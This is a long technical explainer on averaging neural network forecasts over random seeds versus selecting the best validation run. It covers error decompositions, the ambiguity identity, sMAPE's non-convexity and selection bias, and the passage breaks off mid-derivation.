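# Averaging neural network forecasts over random initialisations, and when this beats picking the best validation model

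## What is a neural forecaster, and why does training it twice give two different forecasts?

A neural forecaster is a neural network that takes past values of a series, and sometimes other inputs, and outputs future values. Analysts have used these networks for electricity load, tourism, river floods, consumer goods and many other series. A network's output depends on its weights, numbers that a training procedure sets from data. The procedure starts from random weights and makes further random choices. Training the same network twice on the same data therefore produces different weights and different forecasts for the same future value.

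A run is one complete training from its own random starting point, and the seed is the number that fixes the run's random choices. An analyst who has completed several runs can keep the model from one, usually the one with the lowest error on data held back for choosing between them. Alternatively, the analyst can use a seed ensemble, which takes the mean or median of the forecasts from several runs that differ only in seed.

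### From past values to a forecast

Kourentzes, Barrow and Crone (2013), in *Neural Network Ensemble Operators for Time Series Forecasting*, write the one-step forecast of a multilayer perceptron, at that time the most common design for forecasting, as

$$\hat y_{t+1} = \beta_0 + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta_h \, g\left(\gamma_{0h} + \sum_{i=1}^{I} \gamma_{hi}\, p_i\right)$$

The inputs $p_1,\dots,p_I$ are mostly lagged values, such as the latest twelve months of sales in a monthly series. Each of the $H$ hidden nodes multiplies every input by a separate weight, sums the results, adds a constant, and passes the total through an S-shaped curve $g$, usually the logistic function or the hyperbolic tangent (tanh). The output node multiplies each hidden node's result by a further weight, then adds up the products and another constant. With twelve lags and five hidden nodes, training sets 71 numbers.

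If $g$ were a straight line, the formula would reduce to a linear regression of the next value on past ones. Because $g$ is curved, the effect of one lag can depend on the level of the others. The curve also flattens at both ends, which tends to dampen extreme inputs, as Hyndman and Athanasopoulos point out in *Neural network models*, a section of their textbook *Forecasting: Principles and Practice*.

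The formula gives a forecast one step ahead. For longer horizons, the function described in R Documentation's *nnetar {forecast}* (R is a programming language for statistics) works recursively. It feeds the forecast for the next period back in as a lagged input, forecasts the period after that, and so on. Many newer networks output the whole horizon at once, or in blocks. They are also far larger, and two forecasters from 2026 discussed below have 146,505 and 109.1 million weights. Their layers differ from the perceptron's, but they also map past values to future ones using weights found by training.

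### Fitting the weights

The raw material of training is a set of pairs, each made of a window of past values and the value or values that came next. For any setting $w$ of the weights, the network has some average squared error over these pairs. Stochastic gradient descent lowers that error in small steps. At each step the training program draws a small batch $B$ of pairs and works out, by a procedure called back-propagation, how the batch's average error $L_B$ changes with each weight. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error:

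$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, \nabla L_B(w)$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. One pass through all the training pairs is an epoch.

Error on the pairs used for fitting is a poor guide to error on new data, so analysts split the series in time order. They fit the network to the earliest part (training data), use the next part (validation data) to decide when to stop training or to choose between runs, and use the latest part (test data) only to measure the final forecast's error. *KAIROSAGENT* (Feng, Shan and colleagues, 2026) uses one benchmark split 70/10/20 per cent in this way and another split 60/20/20. A random split would put the days just before and after each test day into the training data. A network could then score well by interpolating between them, which it can't do in a real forecast because the later values aren't known yet.

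Training error tends to keep falling as training continues, because a flexible network can fit noise as well as pattern. Validation error typically falls for a while and then rises. Early stopping ends the run near that turning point by measuring validation error after every epoch and halting once a set number of epochs has passed without improvement. *Entropy Guided Dynamic Patch Segmentation for Time Series Transformers* (Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical setting for a small auxiliary network inside its forecaster, with at most 50 epochs and a halt after five without improvement. Early stopping means that the validation data have already shaped every run before anyone uses them to compare runs.

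In the 1990s, Faraway and Chatfield fitted a variety of networks to a well-known series of airline passenger numbers in *Time series forecasting with neural networks*. They found that a network with a good fit could still forecast poorly, which is the problem early stopping guards against. They also warned that the fitting routine might fail to converge, or might stop at a local minimum, where every small step raises the error although lower points exist elsewhere.

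### Four measures of error

Mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared differences between outcomes $y_t$ and forecasts $\hat y_t$:

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (y_t - \hat y_t)^2$$

It depends on the units of the series and gives large misses extra weight. Mean absolute scaled error (MASE) removes the units. It divides the mean absolute error by the error that a naive forecast, which repeats the value from one season earlier, makes on the past data $x_1,\dots,x_L$:

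$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat y_t|}{\frac{1}{L-s}\sum_{t=s+1}^{L} |x_t - x_{t-s}|}$$

Here $s$ is the length of the season, for example 12 for monthly data, or 1 if the series has no season. Symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) divides each absolute error by the average size of forecast and outcome:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{|y_t - \hat y_t|}{(|y_t| + |\hat y_t|)/2}$$

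The overall weighted average (OWA) is the score of the M4 competition, a large forecasting contest held in 2018. It expresses sMAPE and MASE relative to those of a benchmark called Naive2, which repeats the last value after adjusting for the season, and averages the two ratios:

$$\text{OWA} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive2}}} + \frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive2}}}\right)$$

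Suppose a model forecasts 110, the outcome is 100, and the naive forecast has typically missed by 20 on that series. The squared error is 100, the MASE is 0.5 and the sMAPE is 9.5 per cent. If Naive2 has a MASE of 0.8 and an sMAPE of 12 per cent on the same target, the model's OWA is about 0.71. An OWA below 1 means the model beat Naive2 on this combined measure.

### Where the randomness comes in

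A seed starts a pseudorandom number generator, and *We need to talk about random seeds* (Bethard, 2022) lists what usually depends on that generator. It sets the starting weights, and it can also decide which training pairs go into which batch, and so the order of the steps. It also controls dropout, which disables a random subset of hidden nodes at each training step to keep the network from relying too heavily on any of them. Some training recipes add more randomness. For instance, *TinyCast* (Steinhauser, 2026) reverses each training window in time with probability one half, and flips its sign with the same probability.

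Two training runs with the same seed can still differ. Bethard points out that TensorFlow, a widely used software library, has a history of giving different results from the same seed, especially on graphics processors. One cause is rounding, which can make a sum depend on the order of addition. For example, a computer that keeps four significant digits gets 1000 if it adds 0.4 to 1000 and then adds another 0.4, but 1001 if it adds the two small numbers first. Graphics processors split long sums among many units, and the order of addition can change from one run to the next. Steinhauser notes that this, together with automatic selection of the numerical routines, can make repeats of the same training differ in the last digits. Thousands of later steps can then enlarge the difference.

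The effect of the starting weights is visible in a network with only two of them. Kourentzes and colleagues use

$$\hat y = \tanh\left(w_2 \tanh(w_1 y)\right)$$

where $y$ is a single past value. They mapped the error for weights between −10 and 10 and marked six random starts along with the points where training ended. The end points differ, and even small differences at the start could lead to different final weights.

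This can happen without any local minimum. Near zero, tanh is almost a straight line of slope 1, so for small inputs the forecast is roughly $w_1 w_2 y$. Suppose the training values are all small and the best-fitting product is 0.5. Then every pair of weights with $w_1 w_2 = 0.5$ fits almost equally well. The gradients for $w_1$ and $w_2$ are a common factor times $w_2$ and $w_1$ respectively, so small steps bring the product to 0.5 while leaving $w_1^2 - w_2^2$ nearly unchanged. The starting weights therefore determine where on the curve $w_1 w_2 = 0.5$ the run ends. One run might finish at $(w_1, w_2) = (0.5, 1)$ and another at $(2, 0.25)$. For an input of 0.1 they forecast 0.050 and 0.049. For an input of 1, well outside the training values, they forecast 0.43 and 0.24.

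Networks with different weights can give the same forecast. Reversing the signs of both $w_1$ and $w_2$ leaves this network's output unchanged, as does swapping hidden nodes in a larger network. A seed ensemble therefore averages forecasts rather than weights. For example, the weight pairs (0.5, 1) and (−0.5, −1) give identical forecasts, but averaging the weights gives (0, 0), which forecasts zero for every input.

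### How far apart the runs land

Abeywickrama and colleagues measured the spread for their forecaster, EntroPE, which cuts a series into segments at the points where the next value is hard to predict. They trained it with five seeds, using the same network width and depth, number of attention heads (units that weigh parts of the input against one another), threshold for cutting segments, and learning rate each time. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the test MSE across the seeds. ETTh1 and ETTh2 are hourly records from electricity transformers, ETTm1 and ETTm2 are 15-minute records, and Weather contains 21 meteorological variables. The horizon is the number of time steps forecast.

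| Series | Horizon 96 | Horizon 192 | Horizon 336 | Horizon 720 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTh1 | 0.385 ± 0.004 | 0.430 ± 0.001 | 0.460 ± 0.004 | 0.468 ± 0.013 |
| ETTh2 | 0.333 ± 0.005 | 0.409 ± 0.007 | 0.405 ± 0.004 | 0.442 ± 0.012 |
| ETTm1 | 0.344 ± 0.006 | 0.384 ± 0.003 | 0.413 ± 0.007 | 0.473 ± 0.006 |
| ETTm2 | 0.189 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.005 | 0.336 ± 0.007 | 0.432 ± 0.010 |
| Weather | 0.172 ± 0.001 | 0.217 ± 0.000 | 0.273 ± 0.001 | 0.346 ± 0.001 |

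On ETTh1 the standard deviation is 2.8 per cent of the mean at 720 hours and 0.2 per cent at 192 hours. A standard deviation estimated from five values is imprecise. For normally distributed scores, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. That imprecision is too small to explain the gap between standard deviations of 0.001 and 0.013. The three largest standard deviations all occur at the longest horizon, but on Weather the standard deviation is 0.001 or below at every horizon, so a long horizon is not enough by itself to make runs diverge.

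Spreads of this size can matter when researchers rank models. Abeywickrama and colleagues ran a separate comparison over three seeds. Averaged over the four horizons, four forecasters scored between 0.283 and 0.285 on ETTm2, with standard deviations of 0.001 to 0.002, so another set of seeds could easily reorder them. EntroPE's lead over the runner-up on ETTh1 (0.427 against 0.437, each ± 0.004) looks safer.

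Pretrained forecasters, which developers train on a large collection of series and then apply to new series without further fitting, have shown much less variation between runs. Steinhauser trained TinyCast, the network with 146,505 weights, from three seeds. Each run's score was its MASE divided by that of the seasonal naive forecast, combined by a geometric mean over 97 benchmark configurations. The three scores averaged 0.7743, and the highest was 0.0009 above the lowest. Two of them were 0.0002 apart, so the standard deviation is about 0.0005. Each run's weights were an average of eight copies saved late in training, and Steinhauser credits this averaging with removing most of the variation between runs.

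KairosAgent joins a language model, which describes the likely shape of the future in words, to a numerical forecaster. Feng and colleagues trained it three times with different seeds and found an average MSE of 0.689 ± 0.001 over six datasets. The numerical part started from pretrained weights, so most of its starting point was the same for every seed. On ClusterTrace, a sparse and irregular record from a computing cluster, the MSE was still spread by 1.3 per cent (0.891 ± 0.012), which is comparable to several of EntroPE's spreads. On FNSPID, a financial dataset, the spread rounded to zero.

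TinyCast's 0.0009 and EntroPE's 0.013 are not directly comparable, because the first is the spread of an average over 97 configurations, in which ups and downs partly cancel, and the second is for one series at one horizon. Pretraining may well make runs agree more closely, but these experiments do not isolate its effect.

All of these numbers also describe scores. Seed variance is instead the variance of the forecasts for one target across runs trained on the same data, and it can be large even when the scores agree. For example, if the outcome is 10 and two runs forecast 9 and 11, both have a squared error of 1, but their forecasts differ by 2 and their mean equals the outcome.

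### What to do with K runs

Someone with $K$ runs can use any one of them, use the one with the best validation score, or combine them all. Bethard found all three practices among 85 language-processing articles from 2015 to 2021 that mention random seeds and neural networks. Researchers fixed a single seed in 24 of the articles, used seeds to select a model in 12, and built an ensemble in 13. In the rest, they used seeds to study sensitivity or to compare models. Bethard considers selection and ensembling safe and a single fixed seed risky, partly because an untuned seed is likely to understate what the network can do.

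Forecasters tend to combine the networks from several training runs. Hyndman and Athanasopoulos say that a network is usually trained several times from random starting points and the results averaged, which the R function does automatically. Kourentzes and colleagues also argue for combining, because the run that scores best on the selection criterion may still lose accuracy on new data.

A run chosen arbitrarily has, in expectation, the average error of all the runs. Choosing the run with the lowest validation error improves on this only to the extent that validation error predicts test error, which it often does poorly. Combining the runs' forecasts partly cancels the errors peculiar to single runs, so the analyst doesn't have to judge which run is best, but must keep all $K$ networks and evaluate each one for every forecast.

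## Why does averaging several runs reduce the error?

When runs are trained on the same data, their forecast errors are partly shared and partly due to their random seeds. Averaging the forecasts shrinks the part due to the seeds but doesn't change the shared part. For squared error, a short derivation gives the size of each part.

### The error of a mean of M runs

We fix the training data, the validation data and the whole training recipe except the seed. We write one future value $y$ as $\mu + \varepsilon$, where $\mu$ is the best possible forecast from the available inputs and $\varepsilon$ is unpredictable noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$.

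Let $f_m$ be the forecast of run $m$. With the data fixed, $f_m$ varies only with the seed, apart from rounding error, so runs with independently chosen seeds are independent draws from one distribution. The mean of this distribution, $c$, is the value that the average forecast approaches as more runs are added, and its variance, $B$, is the seed variance.

Now average $M$ runs, which may be all $K$ that the analyst has trained or only some of them, and call the result $\bar f$. Its expected value is $c$. The variances of independent draws add up, and dividing a sum by $M$ divides its variance by $M^2$, so the variance of $\bar f$ is $MB/M^2 = B/M$. The error of the mean has three parts:

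$$y - \bar f = \varepsilon + (\mu - c) + (c - \bar f)$$

Square this and take the expectation over noise and seeds. The cross terms vanish, because $\varepsilon$ and $c - \bar f$ are independent with mean zero and $\mu - c$ is a constant. That leaves

$$E\left[(y-\bar f)^2\right] = \underbrace{\sigma_\varepsilon^2 + (\mu - c)^2}_{A} + \frac{B}{M}$$

The gap $\mu - c$ combines shared bias with the error due to the particular training sample. Shared bias is the tendency of this network design and training procedure to err in a certain direction whatever data it gets. A single sample isn't enough to separate the two, and averaging over seeds changes neither. For a whole test set, $A$ and $B$ become averages over the targets, and the formula has the same form.

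Suppose the noise variance is 4, the gap is 1 and the seed variance is 3, so $A = 5$ and $B = 3$. A single run has an expected MSE of 8, two runs averaged have 6.5, three have 6 and ten have 5.3. Adding more runs brings the expected MSE closer to 5 but never below it. Averaging can therefore reduce the error by at most $B/(A+B)$, or 37.5 per cent here. If the noise variance were 40, the same seed variance would make up less than 7 per cent of the error, and averaging would barely change the scores.

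$A$ is also the expected product of two different runs' errors, because the seed-specific parts are independent and drop out of the product. Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026), in *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, write the loss of an ensemble as the expected product of two members' errors, plus the rest of a single member's loss divided by the number of members. With just two runs, the average product of their errors over a test set estimates $A$, and half the average squared difference between their forecasts estimates $B$.

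Naftaly, Intrator and Horn (1997), in *Optimal ensemble averaging of neural networks*, applied this reasoning to time-series networks that differed only in their starting weights. They stressed that averaging doesn't eliminate the variance that comes from a limited training set. On yearly sunspot numbers, the error they measured was nearly linear in $1/M$, as the formula implies.

### When the training data vary too

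Textbooks often use a different formula, which includes a correlation. It gives the variance of the averaged forecast when the training sample is redrawn as well as the seeds.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of one run's forecast over both sources of chance. Two runs trained on the same sample now have correlated forecasts, since a sample that happens to contain an unusually strong upswing pushes both of them up. Call the correlation $\rho$. The variance of the mean collects $M$ variances and $M(M-1)$ covariances:

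$$\text{Var}(\bar f) = \frac{M\sigma^2 + M(M-1)\rho\sigma^2}{M^2} = \rho\sigma^2 + \frac{(1-\rho)\sigma^2}{M}$$

This looks inconsistent with the derivation above, which treated the runs as independent. But that independence holds only for a given training sample $D$. Given $D$, the runs scatter independently around their centre $c_D$. When the sample changes, the centre moves and takes all the runs with it, so the covariance between two runs is exactly the variance of $c_D$ across samples. The rest of a run's variance is its seed variance $B_D$, averaged over samples:

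$$\rho\sigma^2 = \text{Var}_D(c_D), \qquad (1-\rho)\sigma^2 = E_D[B_D]$$

The same expression for $\rho$ appears in *Ex. 15.5*, a worked exercise on random forests, which average many randomised decision trees.

The sample error is part of the constant $(\mu-c)^2$ inside $A$ when the training data are fixed, and becomes the variance $\rho\sigma^2$ when they vary. More runs don't reduce it in either case. In the numerical example, suppose the design has no bias on average over samples, and the squared gap of 1 is typical. Then $\sigma^2 = 1 + 3 = 4$ and $\rho = 1/4$. Adding the noise variance of 4 gives an expected MSE of $4 + 1 + 3/M$, the same $5 + 3/M$ as before.

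Correlation therefore raises the error that remains however many networks are averaged, but the part that averaging removes still falls as $1/M$. On a second dataset, of solar measurements, Naftaly and colleagues found that this part fell as $M^{-0.81}$, and they took this as a sign that the networks were correlated. That interpretation is somewhat doubtful, because equal correlation between every pair can't produce such an exponent. They formed all their ensembles from 60 networks, so chance in which networks were grouped together may account for some of the departure from $1/M$.

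It is easy to confuse $\rho$ with the correlation between two runs' errors across the dates of a test set. That correlation is usually high, because the runs share the noise and the bias as well as the sample. If the errors average zero, it is about $A/(A+B)$, or 0.625 in the example. A value of 0.95 would mean that averaging can reduce the MSE by at most about 5 per cent. It would not indicate a problem with the seeds.

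### An identity for any set of forecasts

The results so far are about expectations, but Krogh and Vedelsby (1995), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, give a relation between error and ambiguity that holds exactly for any particular set of forecasts and any particular outcome. They define ambiguity as the average squared distance of the forecasts from their mean.

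To prove it, write each run's error as $y - f_m = (y - \bar f) + (\bar f - f_m)$, square it, and average over the runs. The cross term is $2(y-\bar f)$ times the average of $\bar f - f_m$, and that average is zero by the definition of a mean. Rearranging gives

$$(y-\bar f)^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(y-f_m)^2 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}(f_m-\bar f)^2$$

The squared error of the mean forecast equals the average squared error of the runs minus their ambiguity, which is the average squared difference between each run's forecast and the mean forecast. The proof uses no probability and doesn't require independent runs. The result also holds for weighted averages if the weights sum to one.

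If three runs forecast 96, 103 and 107, their mean is 102. Their squared distances from the mean are 36, 1 and 25, so the ambiguity, which is the average of these, is 20.67. The table applies the identity to three possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Squared errors of the three runs | Average of the three | Minus ambiguity | Squared error of the mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 16, 9, 49 | 24.67 | 20.67 | 4 |
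| 104 | 64, 1, 9 | 24.67 | 20.67 | 4 |
| 110 | 196, 49, 9 | 84.67 | 20.67 | 64 |

The mean's squared error is 20.67 lower than the average squared error of the runs in every row. This difference, the ambiguity, depends only on the forecasts, so it can be computed before the outcome is known. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that it is also a lower bound on the runs' average squared error, because the mean's squared error can't be negative. So if the runs disagree widely, they must be inaccurate on average, but they can also be inaccurate when they agree closely.

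The mean forecast can beat the average run and still do worse than a particular run. When the outcome is 100, the mean beats all three runs. When it is 104, the run that forecast 103 does better than the mean. When it is 110, two of the three runs do better, and one of them has a squared error of 9, compared with 64 for the mean. Over a test set, a run beats the mean exactly when its MSE is below the average run's MSE by more than the average ambiguity. The identity allows this, but finding such a run in advance is a separate problem.

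The identity agrees with the formula $A + B/M$. Over random seeds, the expected ambiguity of $M$ runs is $B(1-1/M)$. This is less than $B$ because the runs are closer to their own mean than to the true centre $c$. Subtracting the expected ambiguity from the average run's $A + B$ leaves $A + B/M$. For the three forecasts, dividing the summed squared distances from their mean by 2 instead of 3 gives an estimate of 31 for $B$.

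Averaging identical networks gains nothing, but making runs disagree more helps only if the average run doesn't get worse by the same amount. Krogh and Vedelsby tried to increase disagreement by withholding a different part of the training data from each of five networks. With 40 of 200 examples withheld from each, the ensemble's error was about the same as with none withheld, and other set-ups lowered or raised the error. In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) added a training penalty to make networks disagree more. Disagreement rose at every network size, but the individual networks got worse, which cancelled most of the gain.

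### Other error measures, and the exception for sMAPE

For squared error the identity gives the exact gain. Many other measures at least guarantee that averaging does no harm relative to the average run. A loss $L$ is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. For any convex loss,

$$L(\bar f) \le \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} L(f_m)$$

This is Jensen's inequality. It applies to absolute error, and so to MASE, which divides absolute error by a number that doesn't depend on the forecast. But the inequality can be an equality. With the three forecasts above and an outcome of 100, the absolute errors are 4, 3 and 7, which average 4.67, and the mean's error is only 2. With an outcome of 110, all three forecasts are too low. Their absolute errors average 8, and the mean's error is also 8. In absolute error, averaging gains only when the forecasts fall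 on both sides of the outcome. (The argument is about the mean, and the median has a weaker guarantee.)

Mattei and Garreau (2023) prove in *Are Ensembles Getting Better All the Time?* that if the loss is convex and the members are interchangeable, such as runs that differ only in seed, the expected loss never rises as the ensemble grows. Leaving out each of $M+1$ runs in turn gives $M+1$ ensembles of $M$ runs. The mean of all $M+1$ forecasts equals the average of these smaller ensembles' mean forecasts. By convexity, its loss is at most the average of their losses, and each has the expected loss of an $M$-run ensemble. The result is about expected loss, so an extra run can still make a particular ensemble worse.

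The guarantee fails for sMAPE. For a positive outcome $y$ and a positive forecast $f$ above it, the percentage error is

$$s(f) = 200\,\frac{f-y}{f+y} = 200\left(1 - \frac{2y}{f+y}\right), \qquad s''(f) = -\frac{800\,y}{(f+y)^3} < 0$$

When the forecast is above the outcome, the second derivative is negative, so the curve bends downwards and Jensen's inequality reverses. The curve is convex below the outcome. The difference arises because the error is divided by the forecast. Raising a forecast that is already too high also raises the divisor, so each extra unit adds less to the measured error than the one before.

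Suppose the outcome is 100 and two runs forecast 120 and 180. Their sMAPEs are 18.2 and 57.1 per cent, which average 37.7 per cent, but their mean forecast, 150, has an sMAPE of 40 per cent. In absolute error, the mean forecast and the average run tie at 50. The mean forecast can also have a worse sMAPE than the average run when the forecasts fall on both sides of the outcome, as with 99 and 1,000.

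When runs lie close together, averaging them raises sMAPE only slightly. If the outcome is 100, forecasts of 105 and 115 have an average sMAPE of 9.42 per cent, and their mean has 9.52. If the runs' common centre lies above the outcome and the runs stay close to it, expected sMAPE rises slightly as the ensemble grows. Mattei and Garreau show more generally that if a smooth loss is concave at the value an ensemble approaches, adding members eventually increases the expected loss. Because half of OWA comes from sMAPE, OWA also lacks the guarantee that the mean forecast scores no worse than the runs do on average.

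### What averaging can't remove

Every term in $A$ survives, however many runs go into the mean. This matters most when something changes after the training data end.

Suppose monthly sales grew by 10 units a month throughout the training and validation data, reached 1,000, and then stopped growing. Six months later sales are still 1,000, but three runs forecast 1,055, 1,060 and 1,065. Their mean is 60 too high, for a squared error of 3,600. The squared errors of the individual runs average 3,617, so averaging the forecasts removes less than half a per cent of the squared error. If 1,060 is also the centre $c$, a thousand more runs would leave the forecast 60 too high. Selection would do little better, since the best of the three runs is still 55 too high, and validation data from the years of growth give no reason to prefer it.

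The three forecasts are within 10 units of one another, which shows that the seed made little difference, but not that the forecasts are reliable. Krogh and Vedelsby describe the general pattern, in which strongly biased networks implement similar functions and agree even far from the training data, so their ensemble is about as bad as its members. To reduce this kind of error, an analyst has to shift the centre of the forecasts, for instance with newer data, an input that signals the change, or a different kind of model.

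### Several networks, or one larger one?

The comparison so far is between the mean of $M$ runs and one run of the same size. Before training starts, the same resources could instead be used to train a single network with $M$ times as many weights. Recent theory is divided on which is better for large networks, and it seems to depend on whether the networks learn their own features and how much data they have.

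Much of the theory uses random-feature models. In the perceptron formula from the previous section, this means leaving the hidden nodes' weights at their random starting values and fitting only the output weights. Training then reduces to linear regression, so exact results are possible, but different seeds still give different forecasts.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, study such models with more features than training examples and little or no penalty on large weights. They prove that, without a penalty, the average of infinitely many of these models makes the same predictions as a single model with infinitely many features. Width therefore doesn't change the centre $c$, but the seed variance is roughly inversely proportional to the number of features $N$. If the seed variance is $v/N$, averaging $M$ models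 reduces it to $v/(MN)$, and so does training one model with $MN$ features. On this account, seed variance measures how much the forecast would change if the network were much larger.

They also tested ordinary neural networks, which do learn their hidden weights, on a housing dataset with 12,000 training examples. Ensembles of three-layer networks had about the same error as single larger networks with the same total number of weights.

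Ruben, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles*, reach a stronger conclusion against ensembles. They split the error as above, into a fixed term plus a variance divided by the number of members. They then divide a fixed total of random features among several models and choose the best penalty on large weights for each arrangement. Under their assumptions, the expected error is always lowest with one large model and rises each time the features are divided further, because, with the bias held constant, enlarging a model cuts variance faster than adding models does. The increase is slight when each small model still has far more features than there are training examples, but it can be large otherwise. In their image experiments, ensembles came close to the lowest error over a wider range of penalties, which could help an analyst who can't tune the penalty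 carefully.

Both theories leave out feature learning, which Ruben and colleagues say could allow real networks to be exceptions to their result. Experiments on language models, which forecast the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text, provide evidence that real networks are exceptions. The loss in these experiments is the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the true token, measured in nats. When the ensemble averages its members' log-probabilities, the gain again follows a $1/M$ law to a first approximation, even though this loss isn't a squared error.

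Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, limited the training text to 200 million tokens but did not limit computation. They tuned the weight penalty, learning rate and number of epochs for each network size. As a single network grew, its loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.43. As they added more networks of 300 million weights each, the ensemble's loss fell towards an estimated limit of 3.34, and three networks were enough to get below 3.43. Both limits are extrapolations from fitted curves, but repeating the single-network fit with three seeds moved its limit by at most 0.02, far less than the gap of 0.09. They take a possible explanation from earlier theory, in which several features can each identify the right answer. In that theory, a single network tends to learn only one of these features. Separately trained networks learn different ones, so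 their average uses more of the evidence than any one network does.

Yang and colleagues found a larger gap when they trained on 100 million tokens for up to 40 epochs. The averaged forecasts of four networks had a loss 0.16 nats per token lower than one network of twice the width, which has about as many weights as the four combined. They used no weight penalty, so some of that gap may come from overfitting by the larger network. Overfitting is less likely to explain the gap that Kim and colleagues found, because they tuned the penalty at every size.

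With plentiful data, the larger network usually still wins. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared language models at equal total size or equal training cost and found that most ensembles had the higher loss. They also derived a condition for this to change. Suppose the ensemble's gain over its average member is $(1-1/M)\,b N^{-\gamma}$ for members with $N$ weights, and the part of a network's loss that depends on its size is $aN^{-\alpha}$. On the same data, the ensemble beats a network $M$ times as large when

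$$\left(1-\frac{1}{M}\right) b\,N^{-\gamma} > a\left(1 - M^{-\alpha}\right)N^{-\alpha}$$

If $\gamma$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the left side shrinks more slowly than the right as networks grow, and beyond some size the ensemble outperforms the larger network. In every model family measured, the ensemble gain fell more slowly than the reducible loss, with exponents between 0.08 and 0.20 for the gain and between 0.16 and 0.31 for the loss. The gap between ensembles and larger networks generally narrowed with size, and on specialised material such as music notation and chess games, some ensembles had already overtaken the larger network. For ordinary text, the crossover is mostly still an extrapolation that depends on both power laws continuing to hold.

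A neural forecaster trained on one series, or a few hundred, passes over a small dataset many times. This is closer to the experiments with limited text than to those with plentiful text, so we have some reason to expect several moderate networks to do at least as well as one very large one. This evidence is indirect because none of these large-network comparisons used time series. The housing experiment, which also had limited data, found no real difference.

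## Why is the best run on validation data often not the best on test data?

An analyst who keeps the run with the lowest validation error may find that its error is higher on test data than on validation data, that another run has a lower test error, or that averaging the forecasts from all the runs would have been more accurate.

The run with the lowest validation error, the winner, can have a higher error on test data, lose to another run, or lose to the mean of the runs' forecasts. Each can happen without the others, though people often treat them as a single problem. If the test period is harder to forecast than the validation period, every run's error rises, but the winner may still be the best run. If the test period is easier, the winner's error can fall while another run's error falls further. The mean can also beat every run, as it did in the earlier example with forecasts of 96,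 103 and 107 and an outcome of 100.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, give separate definitions for the first two disappointments. They study hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate or the number of hidden nodes, but the definitions work equally well for seeds. For a winner $w$ chosen from several runs $m$,

$$\text{gap} = \text{test}(w) - \text{val}(w), \qquad \text{regret} = \text{test}(w) - \min_m \text{test}(m)$$

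They call the gap meta-overfitting. They add that a large gap may not affect which model is chosen, because validation errors are used mainly to rank the candidates. Comparing the chosen model with the mean forecast also depends on the variance across seeds, and needs a separate rule.

### Ten equally good runs

Suppose ten runs are equally good, and each would have an MSE of 8 over a very long period. Because the validation window is short, each run's validation MSE differs from 8 by chance, with a standard deviation of 2, independently of the other runs. If the scores are normally distributed, the lowest of the ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean, so the best run's expected validation MSE is $8 - 1.54 \times 2 = 4.9$. Its expected MSE on new data is 8, the same as for the other nine.

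Selection bias makes the best run's validation score overstate how good the run is, because the analyst chose it partly for its luck on the validation data. Here, the best of the ten runs appears to be 3.1 better than the average run and 1.1 better than the runner-up, but both leads are pure luck, and its chance of being the best run on test data is one in ten. Training more runs increases this bias. The lowest validation error is expected to be 3.9 with 30 runs and 3.0 with 100, but the chosen run's expected test error is still 8.

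Here, picking the run with the lowest validation error is no worse than picking one at random, but it would be a mistake to expect an MSE of 4.9 from it on test data.

A run can also score well on test data by chance. If the test window is as short as the validation window, the lowest test MSE among the ten runs will average about 4.9, and the validation winner's will average 8. The measured regret then averages 3.1, even though all ten runs are equally good. Comparing a chosen model with the best one on test data therefore tends to overstate how much a better choice could have gained, especially when there is little test data.

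*Valuing Winners* (2026) reports the same pattern in simulations of randomised experiments where an analyst picks the treatment with the best measured result. The bias in the winner's measured result was largest with small samples, large noise and near-ties, and shrank as the samples or true differences grew. Runs that differ only in seed are often near-ties. Measuring the winner on separate data brought the bias close to zero, but left less data for both picking and measuring. Using separate data would give a forecaster a nearly unbiased estimate of the winner's error, but would not improve the winner itself.

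Roth (2026), in *Which Leakage Types Matter?*, measured how much reporting only the best seed inflates scores on a large collection of classification datasets, most of them with a few thousand rows or fewer. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Reporting the best of ten seeds raised the AUC by 0.045 on average and inflated it on 92 per cent of the datasets. The inflation had vanished by 5,000 rows. Roth's main models were logistic regressions and random forests, so the amounts don't carry over to neural forecasters, but the inflation shrank with sample size, as the calculation predicts.

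### Where the luck comes from

The standard deviation of 2 was an assumption, but we can derive it from the quantities that determined the gain from averaging. For date $t$, let $c_t$ be the centre, the forecast that the mean of very many runs approaches. Write $e_t = y_t - c_t$ for the centre's error and $d_{m,t} = f_{m,t} - c_t$ for run $m$'s deviation from the centre. Over $n$ validation dates, the run's MSE is

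$$\text{MSE}_m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_t e_t^2 \;-\; \frac{2}{n}\sum_t e_t\, d_{m,t} \;+\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_t d_{m,t}^2$$

The sum of $e_t^2$ is the same for every run, so it can't affect the ranking. The sum of $d_{m,t}^2$ measures how far run $m$ is from the centre. The sum of products lowers a run's MSE if the run tended to be on the same side of the centre as the outcome.

Much of $e_t$ is noise that no forecaster could have predicted, and a run that deviates in the same direction as the noise is simply lucky. If the noise has variance $\sigma_\varepsilon^2$ and is independent from date to date, this luck has a standard deviation of

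$$s = 2\sigma_\varepsilon\sqrt{\frac{B}{n}}$$

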